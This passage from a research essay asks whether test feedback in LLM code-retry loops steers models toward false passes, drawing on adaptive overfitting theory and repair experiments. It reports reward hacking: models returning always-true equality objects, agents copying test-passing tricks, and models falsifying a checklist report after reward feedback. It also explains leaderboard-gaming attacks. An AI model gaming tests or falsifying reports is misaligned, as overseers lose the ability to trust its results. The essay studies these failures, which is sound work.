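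*Let's Revise Step-by-Step* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats code revision as local search and presents two versions. In the hill-climbing version, the model proposes several revisions of the current program, and the loop moves to the one with the highest score. In the genetic version, the loop picks two high-scoring programs and asks the model to combine their strengths. It uses each program as a parent at most three times, which keeps the population of programs varied. Both versions are feedback-conditioned because they also put test results in the prompt.

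The harder case is HERO, a program optimiser described in *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026). HERO gives the model the task description and the current program, withholds the program's score, and asks for a set of edits. It then uses scores to choose which combination to keep. The model receives no message from the checker, so the second and third premises don't apply, but the checker still determines which program the model sees next. If an edit happens to exploit the scoring script, selection keeps it and later edits build on it.

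Withholding feedback from the prompt therefore doesn't protect against false passes if the loop selects by score. Selection can cause them by a different route from the one the four premises describe. This route requires only that the checker has exploits and that the generator sometimes produces part of an exploit.

### Climbing, eliminating and taking a hint

The main objection to the hill-climbing analogy is that most retry loops lack a score that shows which failed programs are closer to correct. A pass/fail bit gives every failed program the same score. The fraction of tests passed may be little better when there are few tests. Lyu and colleagues note that programming benchmarks often supply two or three public tests per problem, so the pass rate tends to be either 0% or 100%. In their example, two failed programs for a packing problem have the same pass rate. One uses a quick method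 that cannot solve the problem in general. The other is much closer to a solution because it uses the right method, although it contains a bug.

Lyu and colleagues created a slope by training a second model to give higher scores to programs that need fewer revisions to become correct. They then ran the hill-climbing version with each kind of score. All methods in the table had the same budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

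| What guides the choice of program | LiveCodeBench | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, by pass rate on public tests | 30.2% | 10.8% |
| Hill climbing, by pass rate on public tests | 33.5% | 10.3% |
| Hill climbing, by estimated distance from a correct program | 38.4% | 13.3% |

Climbing by pass rate beat independent attempts on LiveCodeBench but fell slightly behind on TACO, which has harder problems. The better score helped on both. These results support the objection, since a handful of tests gave the search little direction. They also suggest that a slope towards *correct* programs exists, though estimating it required a model trained with private tests.

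The second part of the objection is that a single edit is often enough for an exploit. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, some models returned an object whose equality comparison always gives "true", which satisfies every comparison with an expected value. A model that can already produce this exploit doesn't need a series of improving scores to find it.

"Search" therefore covers at least three processes, which the lock can illustrate. A lock that displays the number of correct digits allows climbing, because the guesser can keep the changes that raise the count. A lock that displays "higher" or "lower" after each guess allows *elimination*. A guesser who halves the remaining range each time needs at most 14 guesses, but the changes between guesses can be large. The guess after 5000 might be 7500. A lock that displays "the first digit is 7" gives a *hint*, a piece of the answer that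 the guesser can copy.

Elimination has a well-developed theory in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) analyses a method that uses a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a program, and the verifier looks for a counterexample, an input on which the program is wrong. The learner stores the counterexample and proposes another program that agrees with everything seen so far. The method uses no score, and the new program needn't resemble the old one. If the set of possible programs is finite and every response adds information, the method must terminate.

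The result of elimination depends on the verifier. Jha and Seshia distinguish a verifier that always finds a counterexample when one exists from one that may miss it. A unit-test suite can miss counterexamples, so elimination against it can end with an incorrect program that passes every test.

A message that only stops the generator from writing certain failing programs wouldn't raise the false-pass share. All the passing programs remain, both genuine and false, so g and b grow by the same factor. If the excluded programs made up half of the distribution, g would rise from 0.05 to 0.10 and b from 0.001 to 0.002. The loop would finish sooner, but the share would stay at 2%. The share rises only if the message shifts the generator towards programs that pass falsely.

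The content of the message affects which of these processes is possible. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a code reviewer whose message has three parts: a verdict, a written diagnosis of the bug, and a short program that produces an input on which the code fails. In the experiment, the generator sees the verdict with the diagnosis, the program, or both. The failing input supports elimination but doesn't include the right answer. The diagnosis is a hint, and a sound one points towards the correct repair.

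Copying a hint also differs from local editing. Models shown a failed program often return a near copy of it, so a retry can be local even when the model doesn't use the message. A loop of such retries stays near its starting point and finds neither the genuine solution nor the exploit.

Sometimes the prompt already contains the exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies whether coding agents adopt test-passing tricks from other agents' work. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B seldom did so in their first submission, but in some settings they began to after their code failed and the evaluator returned the failure report. The report didn't need to describe the trick, because the agents had already seen it. Only runs with a failed first submission received feedback, so harder tasks may explain part of the change.

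A hint raises b in one jump, unlike the steady doubling in the earlier example. Suppose g stays at 0.05, while b is 0.001 on the first attempt and 0.05 once the generator has seen an expected value. The false-pass share is then 33% after only two attempts, about as high as the doubling model reaches after eight. A limit on retries would work well against gradual climbing, but less well against a hint like this, because most of the rise in the false-pass share comes with the first retry.

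## How much a checker's message reveals

The second premise was that a checker's messages contain information about how to satisfy it. The amount depends on the kind of message, and we can count it exactly in a small example. A checker runs ten tests on a function whose answer is always a single digit. Someone who knows the ten inputs but not the expected digits submits a program that ignores the task and looks up each input in a table with one digit per test. There are 10¹⁰ possible tables, and exactly one passes.

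### Ten stored digits

A random table passes with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so if the checker returns only pass or fail, independent guesses take 10¹⁰ submissions on average. Keeping a list of rejected tables to avoid repeats halves that average.

If the checker reports how many tests passed, this is the same puzzle as the lock that showed how many digits were right. The table-builder starts with ten zeros and changes one entry at a time, with at most nine changes per entry. This takes at most 91 submissions, including the first, and about 47 on average.

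Now suppose each failure prints the expected value of the first wrong test. The table-builder copies that value into the table and submits again, correcting one entry per failure, so it passes by the eleventh submission. If the checker prints every expected value, the second submission passes.

If the message names all the failed tests, the table-builder never needs more than ten submissions to pass them all, even without the expected values. It submits ten zeros, changes the entries that failed to ones, changes those that still fail to twos, and so on. Each submission tries a new digit in all the unsolved entries at once.

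A longer test suite slows the table-builder under some of these messages but not others. With 1,000 tests, the table-builder needs up to 9,001 submissions if the message gives a count and up to 1,001 if it gives the first wrong value. Ten submissions are still enough if the message names every failed test, and two are enough if it prints every expected value. If each answer could be any whole number up to a million, finding it by trial would take far longer, but copying a printed value would be as easy as before.

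Some strategies use the count more efficiently than changing one entry at a time, but none can guarantee a pass within ten submissions. Each rejected submission returns one of ten counts, from 0 to 9. A fixed strategy therefore has one possible first submission, at most ten possible second submissions, at most a hundred possible third ones, and so on. Over ten rounds, these add up to at most about 1.1 billion different tables, too few to cover all ten billion.

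### The same messages in an honest programmer's hands

Suppose the function should compute a product code's check digit by multiplying the code's digits alternately by 3 and 1, adding the results, and returning the digit that brings the total up to a multiple of ten. A programmer forgets to subtract the total's final digit from ten and returns that digit instead. The checker prints "returned 3; expected 7". The two values add up to ten, which points to the missing subtraction. Adding it fixes every failed test and all the untested codes, whereas the same message gives the table-builder only one entry out of ten.

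A rough model gives a more general comparison of the two. The programmer has 1,000 methods in mind, one of which is right, and each wrong method has a one-in-ten chance of giving the expected digit on any particular test. The programmer knows the ten inputs, works out what every method would return, and after each message discards the methods that conflict with it. The average numbers of submissions are then roughly as follows.

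| What the checker returns after a failure | Honest programmer | Table-builder |
|---|---|---|
| "Fail" | 500 | 10,000,000,000 |
| The number of tests passed | 7 | 47 |
| The first wrong test's expected value | 4 | 10 |
| Every expected value | 2 | 2 |

The richer messages help both the genuine solver and the table-builder, but they help the table-builder far more. When the checker prints only "fail", building the table takes 20 million times as many submissions as solving the task. When it prints every value, the two take the same number, so the exploit is no harder to reach than the genuine solution.

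The number of submissions the programmer needs depends on how hard the task is, while the table-builder's depends on the number of tests and the range of answers. With 1,000 tests and a checker that reveals one expected value per failure, the programmer still needs about four submissions and the table-builder about 900. But if none of the programmer's 1,000 methods is right, no message leads to a genuine pass, while the table-builder needs the same number of submissions as before. Feedback therefore favours a false pass most when the generator can't solve the task and the checker prints the expected answers.

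### Fixed and adaptive queries

The stored digits are an extreme case of a problem that statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied for much longer. These researchers measure a model's accuracy on a *test set*, a collection of examples with known answers, and often reuse the same set for many models. A *query* is one request for a model's score on that set.

Suppose the n examples are independent random draws from the population of cases that the model will face. The measured score is the model's accuracy on the n examples, and the true score is its accuracy over the whole population. For a model chosen before the draw, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two scores differ by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²n). For k models, all chosen before the draw, the probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most k times as large:

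2k exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)), so the margin of error grows like √(log k/n). With 4,000 examples, the margin is 2.1 percentage points for one model, 3.6 points for a thousand models and 4.7 points for a million. The margin therefore grows slowly as more models are tested on the same examples, as long as no model depends on another's score.

A query is *adaptive* if the choice of model depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write this as

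f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}),

where f_t is the model in query t, R_t is its reported score, and A is any rule for choosing the next model. Feedback-conditioned retry has the same form, with programs for models and the checker's messages for scores. The margin above no longer applies, because the scores that shaped f_t came from the same examples that will now test it.

How much damage this does depends on how someone uses the scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) examines how many examples it takes to estimate m averages within a tolerance τ. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, about (log m)/τ² examples are enough. If the analyst receives plain averages and can base later questions on them, the number needed can grow in proportion to m, even with only one adaptive step.

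Dwork and colleagues give an example in which an analyst has n records with d columns of pure noise. Every entry is a random number with a true average of zero. The analyst first asks for the average of each column, which takes d fixed queries. The analyst then builds one measure by adding the columns whose averages came out positive, subtracting the others, and dividing by √d to keep the scale the same. The true average of this measure is still zero, but its expected average on the n records is √(2d/(πn)). With 1,000 records and 100 columns, that is 0.25, while a combination chosen in advance would typically be off by only 0.03. The error is larger because the chosen signs make the columns' accidental deviations add up, when they would otherwise mostly cancel.

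### A majority vote on a leaderboard

Blum and Hardt apply the same idea to machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers compute these scores from some of the hidden labels and keep the rest for a private ranking at the end. Suppose every label is a 0 or a 1 and the leaderboard uses n of them. An entrant who knows nothing about the labels can proceed as follows:

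1. Submit k random lists of zeros and ones.
2. Keep the lists that score above half.
3. For each label, take the majority vote of the lists kept, and submit the result.

Each list in the second step does slightly better than chance on the public labels, with an expected score of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n, or 50.6% for 4,000 labels. The lists are otherwise independent, so on any one label their errors tend to cancel while their small shared advantage adds up. With about k/2 lists voting, the majority vote's advantage over chance grows like √(k/n).

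The table gives the expected public scores for 4,000 labels, from a normal approximation, with the best single list for comparison.

| Random lists submitted | Public score of the best list | Public score of the majority vote | Private score of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

The entrant writes the k random lists without using any scores, so only the final submission is adaptive. Picking the best list is best-of-N sampling, and its undeserved gain grows only with √(log k/n). The majority vote combines the same submissions and scores into a new list, and after 1,000 lists it gains more than four times as much. The private score stays at 50% because the public scores contain no information about the private labels.

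Blum and Hardt ran this attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score improved with more submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to chance. They prove that after k submissions scored on n labels, with probability 2/3, the public error falls below one half by an amount of order √(k/n), provided each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one. For 4,000 labels, 1/√n is about 1.6 percentage points. The competition platform Kaggle then rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was far too fine to prevent the attack. Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that withholds a new score unless it clearly beats the previous best.

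### Counting the possible histories

The √(k/n) rate applies to messages that contain an accuracy score. For other messages, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general measure based on the length of the answers. If all the earlier answers fit into L bits, there are at most 2^L possible histories. The choosing rule A picks one next model for each history, so one could in principle list all of these models before the examples are drawn. The bound for fixed queries then applies to the whole list, with 2^L in place of k. Since log(2^L) is proportional to L, the possible error grows like √(L/n).

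The limit of 11 submissions for the stored digits came from the same kind of count. In a threshold loop that returns only pass or fail, a retry always follows a "fail", so each attempt has only one possible history. T attempts therefore count as T fixed queries, and the error grows like √(log T/n) even though the generator receives a message every time.

A one-bit message can reveal more when the loop may continue after either answer. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) considers a message that shows only whether a model beat the best so far. The first model always does, so if there are seven improvements in 50 queries, the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million possible histories. With 5,000 examples, this widens the guaranteed margin from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

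Comparisons of this kind can be enough for an exploit. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves this for searches that optimise programs, assuming that a program can tell the evaluation cases apart. Suppose the cases fall into m kinds, such as different input sizes, that are equally common in the population, and the search groups these kinds into m/2 pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does better than a neutral one on the first kind and equally worse on the second, and asks which of the two programs scores higher. The answer shows which kind happens to be more common among the N cases in the evaluation. The search then writes a program that does better on the more common kind in each pair and worse on the other. Its true score is the same as the neutral program's, since gains and losses cancel over the population, but its measured score is higher by an amount of order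 √(m/N). Each of the m/2 comparisons gives the search one bit, so the undeserved gain again grows with the square root of the bits received.

Gallego also applies these bounds to a real ten-round search whose evaluation used three configurations. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the measured score differs from the true score by at most a tenth of the possible range, the evaluation would need about 530 configurations if each round returned one bit. It would need about 67,000 if each round returned a full-precision number for each of the three configurations, as the actual system did. With only three configurations, the bounds give no guarantee in either case.

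The number of possible answers matters here too, as it did for the stored digits. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that accuracy scores are harder to exploit when each label has m possible values instead of two. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) gives efficient attacks that reach the known limit. With k queries and n test examples, the largest possible bias is the greater of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, up to logarithmic factors. The second term approaches 1 as k approaches n. This is consistent with the case of ten digits and a count, where no strategy can guarantee a pass in fewer than 11 submissions.

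A detailed score can reveal much more than a count of passed tests. If ten tests were worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 points, the total would show exactly which tests had passed. Log-loss is a score that depends on how confident each prediction is, so entrants on a leaderboard that uses it can create a similar effect by giving different examples different levels of confidence. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) reports an attack that used only log-loss scores. The attack reached a perfect score in the first stage of a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening and ranked fourth out of 848 on that stage's leaderboard.

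### What the bounds leave open

The theory requires the examples to be independent random draws from the cases that matter. Programmers usually choose unit tests by hand, often to cover edge cases, so the fraction that passes doesn't estimate how often a program is right. The theory also concerns average scores, whereas a threshold loop usually requires every test to pass. The formulas therefore can't be used to calculate the false-pass share for a typical retry loop. But the same mechanism still applies, and messages about particular tests can improve the results on those tests without improving them elsewhere.

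The upper bounds apply to language models as well as to people, because they hold regardless of how the generator chooses its next attempt. The attacks show only that some procedure can reach the limit, and a person designed each of them to exploit the scores. A language model trying to solve the task may not exploit the scores in this way.

People who reuse test sets seem to stay well below the limit. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of overfitting, because public scores were often higher than scores on fresh data. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle competitions and, according to Bertran and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Feldman and colleagues reach a similar view of popular benchmarks with many classes. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a competition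 on photo quality and found that public and private scores differed only within ordinary statistical variation.

One possible reason is that real submissions resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that this keeps the bias below the theoretical limit. An analyst learns much less from a thousand models that make nearly the same predictions than from a thousand random lists of predictions. Another possible reason, from Blum and Hardt, is that someone who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the last one learns very little, even if the leaderboard offers more information.

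Bertran and colleagues also found little overfitting in research agents based on Claude. The agents developed machine-learning models on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred rounds, and saw only the score on a validation set. On all eight, scores on data withheld from the agents closely followed the validation scores. Replacing the score with one bit, which showed whether the model had beaten the best so far, gave equal or slightly better results on the withheld data, so the agents apparently made little use of the exact score.

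Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the successful methods. They had a model compress each method into a description of at most 32 tokens, which is too short to contain thousands of validation answers. They then gave the description and the training data to a fresh agent, which beat the original's validation score or came within 5% of it at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

The results changed when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. Some of these tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, which made memorising more rewarding. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than that on the withheld data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

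## Whether models use the feedback

The third premise was that the generator uses the information in the checker's message, which a higher pass rate alone can't establish. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) let seven models repair each failed program up to four times after reading its error message. Every model's pass rate on HumanEval was 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points higher than with a single attempt, but the models would probably have solved some of the additional problems by retrying without any message.

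### Separating the message from the extra try

According to Verma's summary of *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023), self-repair is often no better than drawing more independent samples with the same budget. The fair comparison for a loop with eight retries is therefore eight retries from the original prompt. This is independent resampling, which researchers in this area also call *blind resampling*.

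Blind resampling alone can't isolate the message, because a repair prompt adds both the failed program and the checker's diagnosis. Placebo feedback keeps the failed program and removes the diagnosis. With both controls, the improvement over a single attempt splits into three parts:

feedback − single attempt = (resampling − single attempt) + (placebo − resampling) + (feedback − placebo).

The three parts are the effect of the extra tries, the effect of seeing the failed program, and the effect of the diagnosis, and only the last of these tests the premise.

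A message can also help for reasons unrelated to its diagnosis. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of systems that revise their own work, lists format correction and extra computation among the effects that inflate the results of simple comparisons. For example, if a model surrounds its program with prose that the checker can't run, any retry message might prompt it to return only the code, in which case a placebo would produce the same gain as a real diagnosis.

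### Eight retries with and without the test output

Verma measured all three parts with Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small code models, at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model first wrote one program for each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+. When a program failed, the model had up to eight retries under each of four conditions:

- **Blind resampling:** the original prompt.
- **Placebo:** the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
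- **Test output:** the failed program with a failing input, the expected value and the value it returned.
- **Reflection:** the same test output, with an instruction to explain the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

All retries used the same amount of randomness, and Verma fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before each run. The table gives the share of tasks solved by the end.

| Model | Single attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo | Test output | Reflection |
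|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

With a 1.5B model, the loop with test output scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt. The extra tries raised the score by 18.3 points, seeing the failed program lowered it by 6.1, and the test output added nothing. A developer who compared the loop only with a single attempt would attribute a 12-point gain to feedback, when the same number of retries without feedback would have gained 18.

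Showing the 3B model its failed program lowered its score by 6.9 points, and adding the test output recovered 2.6 of them. At 7B, the differences between blind resampling, test output and reflection were not statistically significant. Reflection scored slightly higher than the other two, but it generated 2.5 times as many tokens as blind resampling.

The difference between test output and placebo was 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at the three sizes, none statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since 2.6 points is only about ten of the 378 tasks.

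### Local retries that the checker didn't steer

To find out why the failed program did harm, Verma measured how similar each attempt was to the one before it. Under blind resampling, 2% to 14% of retries were near-identical to the previous program, compared with 33% to 68% when the prompt included the failed program. Nearly copying a failed attempt is called *anchoring*. At the 68% rate, on average fewer than three of every eight retries differ noticeably from the previous program.

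The average similarity between attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.04 between the placebo and test-output conditions. The models also succeeded about as often in both. The retries were local, since most made small changes to the previous program, but the checker's feedback did not measurably steer them.

This weakens the hill-climbing account for these models. If the generator doesn't use the diagnosis, the diagnosis can't guide it towards an exploit or a genuine repair. But Verma counted successes and did not look for exploits, so similar totals could include different mixes of genuine and false passes.

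Verma also tested whether long prompts distract small models. Adding two solved programs from other tasks had no measurable effect, so the harm seems specific to a model's own failed attempt. The harm was almost the same when the 1.5B model ran at full precision instead of in compressed form. It also appeared in another model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where the 1.3B version's solve rate was 13.8 points lower with the placebo than with blind resampling.

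Across six model configurations, the penalty fell steadily as the first-attempt pass rate rose. Verma argues that this is because a stronger model's failed program is a better starting point, so staying close to it does less harm. But a model that fails fewer tasks also has fewer on which to lose points, which accounts for part of the trend.

The placebo penalty, as a share of the tasks that needed a retry, was 14% to 18% for the four weakest configurations, 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. It was smaller only for the two strongest configurations, which isn't much evidence for what happens above 7B.

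### When facts offset the harm

*Falsification, Not Exposure* reached a different result on the placebo comparison. The study used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and selected 290 hard cases, each a task that one of the models had failed in all eight earlier samples. Each condition allowed four new attempts, and an attempt counted as a success only if it passed both the public tests and a larger set of tests that never appeared in the prompts.

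The diagnosis listed up to six *facts*, each a public test that the program had failed, with its input and expected output. The placebo replaced them with the same number of general reminders about writing correct code.

| What the prompt added to the task | Cases solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| A sentence saying the solution had failed and asking for a different one | 23 |
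| Facts, without the failed program | 15 |
| The sentence and the failed program | 8 |
| The sentence, the failed program and general reminders (placebo) | 11 |
| The sentence, the failed program and facts | 26 |

The sentence alone made little difference, but adding the failed program cut the number of solved cases to 8. The longer prompt may account for some of that drop. Replacing the general reminders with facts raised the number from 11 to 26, which suggests that the models used the diagnosis, but this only brought the result back to the level of blind resampling.

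The effect of the facts didn't hold up well in further tests. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo did slightly better than the facts. A later experiment used 69 cases in which an earlier program already passed at least a third of the public tests. The model solved six more of these cases with the facts than with blind resampling, but only one more than with the placebo. A nearly correct program may therefore be worth showing to the model, whatever message comes with it.

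The main experiment showed no sign that facts led to more false passes. With facts, 26 of the 35 cases that had a program passing the public tests also had one passing the hidden tests, compared with 26 of 42 under blind resampling.

### Using the tests to choose where to edit

A checker's results can also direct a retry without the generator reading them. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested this with three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters, then repeated the experiment with a fourth of 24 billion. Software compared the lines that ran in failing and passing tests, removed the most suspicious ones, and had the model fill the gap. A placebo condition removed the same number of lines elsewhere in the program. Retries in both conditions were local edits, and the test results affected only their location.

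For the first three models, Jha compared the methods on 177 failed programs, with 16 attempts per method. Blind resampling succeeded in 10.1% of attempts, edits targeted at the suspicious lines in 4.3%, and edits at random lines in 1.1%. Targeted edits seemed to do better than random ones when Jha pooled the models, but the difference wasn't statistically clear in any single model. Blind resampling clearly beat targeted edits in two of the three models and in the fourth. In Gemma-4-26B, targeted edits were slightly ahead, but the difference was within the range of chance.

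Anchoring was strong here too. In 48.9% of the targeted attempts, the model reproduced exactly the code that the software had removed. Widening the typical gap from one line to five reduced this to under 5%, but blind resampling still succeeded more often, probably because the rest of the program limited what the model could write in the gap.

A targeted edit takes about 22 generated tokens, and a new program takes 371. Sixteen edits use slightly fewer tokens than one fresh attempt, but together they solved 6.8% of the tasks, compared with 10.1% for a single fresh attempt. Targeted edits are useful only when the token budget is too small for a whole program.

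Even these results needed more tests than a deployed loop would have. With only the public tests, the software could find a usable location in 44 of 488 failed programs. Another 212 passed every public test and failed only hidden ones, so a threshold loop that used the public tests would have accepted them without sending any message.

### Traces, and models that gain from repair

Larger models sometimes do better with feedback than with blind resampling. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They allowed up to six more attempts at tasks that an ordinary error-message loop had failed to solve in six. They compared drawing six independent samples with writing one program and repairing it up to five times using an *execution trace*, a copy of the program with its variables' values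 written beside the lines that produced them.

On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use many software libraries, the traces solved 299 of 1,014 cases and independent samples solved 227. (The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for the traces, but these counts give 29.5%.) The advantage grew with model size. At 7B, the traces solved 93 cases and independent samples solved 84, while at 72B the traces solved 58 and independent samples solved 34. The larger models' remaining tasks were harder, and resampling was less productive on them.

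The traces also reduced anchoring. With traces, 8% of retries returned exactly the same program, compared with 28% in the earlier error-message loop. But the experiment had no placebo, so the improvement might come from anything that makes the model change its code. Testing traces with values from an unrelated run would help show whether the information in the trace matters.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, retrying with traces solved 22 of 449 cases and independent sampling solved 29, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the failing tests were hidden, so for those the loop could report only that a test had failed. Adnan and Kuhn calculate that if one of 1,000 equally likely edits is right, identifying it takes about 10 bits of information, while learning that a particular edit is wrong provides about 0.0014 bits.

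Hidden tests don't fully explain the result, because traces also gave no clear gain on the public tests, where the model could see the failing input. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that these programs more often used the wrong algorithm. A trace of such a program shows the wrong algorithm carried out correctly, so no value looks out of place. They didn't classify the errors to check this.

Arimbur also compared repair with resampling, for four of the seven models. Each method had five attempts at the 164 HumanEval problems.

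| Model | Repair with error messages | Independent resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

The pattern fits the idea that stronger models make better use of feedback, but the two methods also differed in *temperature*, which controls how random the sampling is. Repair ran at 0, so the model always chose its most likely next token, while resampling ran at 0.8. This difference could have favoured either method. Repair could get stuck, because a model that returns its failed program unchanged at temperature 0 will normally do the same in every later round, but resampling at 0.8 may make individual samples less accurate.

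The differences are also small. Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt pass rate ranged from 81.1% to 84.1% across separate sessions at temperature 0, a wider gap than the 2.4 points between repair and resampling. With this model, repair used about half as many tokens as resampling, but repair stopped once an attempt passed, while the resampling count includes all five samples for every problem.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested Iterative Agent Decoding, their loop that puts the best and worst attempts so far in each prompt. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash turn rough sketches into web pages and scored each page by how closely its layout matched a reference. After two attempts, the method scored 24.8 and best-of-N scored 21.5. After six, the scores were 26.8 and 25.8.

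To show that these gains came from feedback, they lowered the temperature to 0.1 or below. Best-of-N stopped improving at about 21.9, while their method still reached about 26. The earlier attempts in the prompt therefore affected the output, but the test is unfair to resampling, which needs randomness to produce different attempts. Verma avoided temperature 0 for retries because the model then returned the same program every time.

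In another experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues made the scores less frequent or less accurate, and the method's lead over best-of-N shrank, so the quality of the feedback seems to matter. But the system also uses the scores to choose which attempts to include in the next prompt and which one to keep, so the experiment doesn't isolate how the model uses the feedback.

Written comments from a second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, made no difference after two attempts and raised the score from 26.8 to 28.0 after six. Those comments required model calls that the basic method didn't use.

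### Model strength, message and budget

Model strength explains some of the disagreement between these studies. Most of the models that lost clearly to blind resampling were small, and feedback did best with larger ones. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because the results for Qwen3.6-27B also differ between studies. In the Lean experiment by Li and Li, it solved more problems with the correct compiler error than with an unrelated one, so it used the message's content. In Jha's experiment, the same model did worse with targeted edits than with fresh attempts. There it received no message and could change only a few lines.

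The kind of feedback also matters. In Arimbur's experiments, models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined-name error identifies the faulty name, whereas a wrong answer can come from almost any line. The experiments did not compare these rates with resampling without feedback, so some errors may just be easier to avoid on a second try. Feedback can still have a large advantage on suitable tasks, as it did on the programming puzzles that Menet and colleagues used.

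Allowing more attempts can reduce the advantage of feedback. Chakraborty and colleagues found that its lead over independent sampling fell from 3.3 points after two attempts to 1.0 after six. Equal numbers of attempts also don't mean equal compute, because a repair prompt is longer than the original.

A limited search of 2026 preprints found no placebo-controlled test on a frontier model released that year, although one may exist. The closest evidence comes from older or smaller models, or from experiments without a true placebo. Lalonde and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, repaired only slightly more programs with test output than with a bare failure notice. Bertran and colleagues tested Claude-based research agents, which apparently made little use of exact scores, but the single bit that replaced the score was not a true placebo because it still showed whether the agents had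 improved.

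## Whether feedback finds exploits that resampling misses

The fourth premise was that the checker's messages make an exploit easier to reach than a genuine solution. A higher pass rate can't show this, because the extra passes may be genuine or false. Researchers have therefore built tasks where they can recognise a false pass, usually by making the tasks impossible to solve honestly.

### A checklist with no honest way to pass

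*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested four OpenAI models of that year on tasks adapted from Denison and colleagues (2024). In the main task, a user has started an expensive training run and asks the model to confirm that a checklist was completed first. The model searches the files and finds that some of the items assigned to it are incomplete. It then has to write `completed_checks=True` or `completed_checks=False` to a file. Reporting the checklist as complete earns a reward of 1, and any other result earns −1. It is too late to do the missing work, so an honest report always earns −1.

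When given a single attempt, the models almost never falsified the report. gpt-4o-mini did so in none of 10,240 attempts, gpt-4o in 0.2% of 1,024, and o1-mini in 1.1% of 256.

The researchers then ran the models in a loop. After a low reward, they told the model its reward, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and had it try again in the same conversation. gpt-4o-mini falsified the report in 2% of 512 runs. The other models reached rates of up to 97%, with 128 runs for gpt-4o and 32 each for o1-mini and o1-preview. In a second version, the researchers repeated the same reflection prompt every time, with up to ten attempts per run in 512 runs and up to five in 128 runs.

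Extra attempts alone don't explain these results. Zero false reports in 10,240 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03% per attempt. Even at that rate, ten independent attempts would produce a false report in about 0.3% of runs, or one or two of the 512, whereas the loop produced one in about ten runs. At o1-mini's rate of 1.1% per attempt, ten independent attempts would produce a false report in about 10% of runs, far below the loop's highest rate.

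Every failed attempt scored −1, so the reward contained very little information. But the file has only two possible values, so once `False` has earned a low reward, the model can find `True` by elimination, without needing scores that rise as it gets closer. Independent attempts rarely produce `True` because the model starts from the same request each time and gives the same honest answer.

It is less clear that the reward itself caused the change, because every retry included both the reward and the request to reflect. Asking a model how it could improve may suggest that its honest report was a mistake, even if the prompt never mentions a score. The system prompt also told the models they were undergoing *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards some outputs over others.

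The experiment also can't test the fourth premise. The task has no genuine solution, so g is zero and the loop could only raise b, the chance of a false pass.

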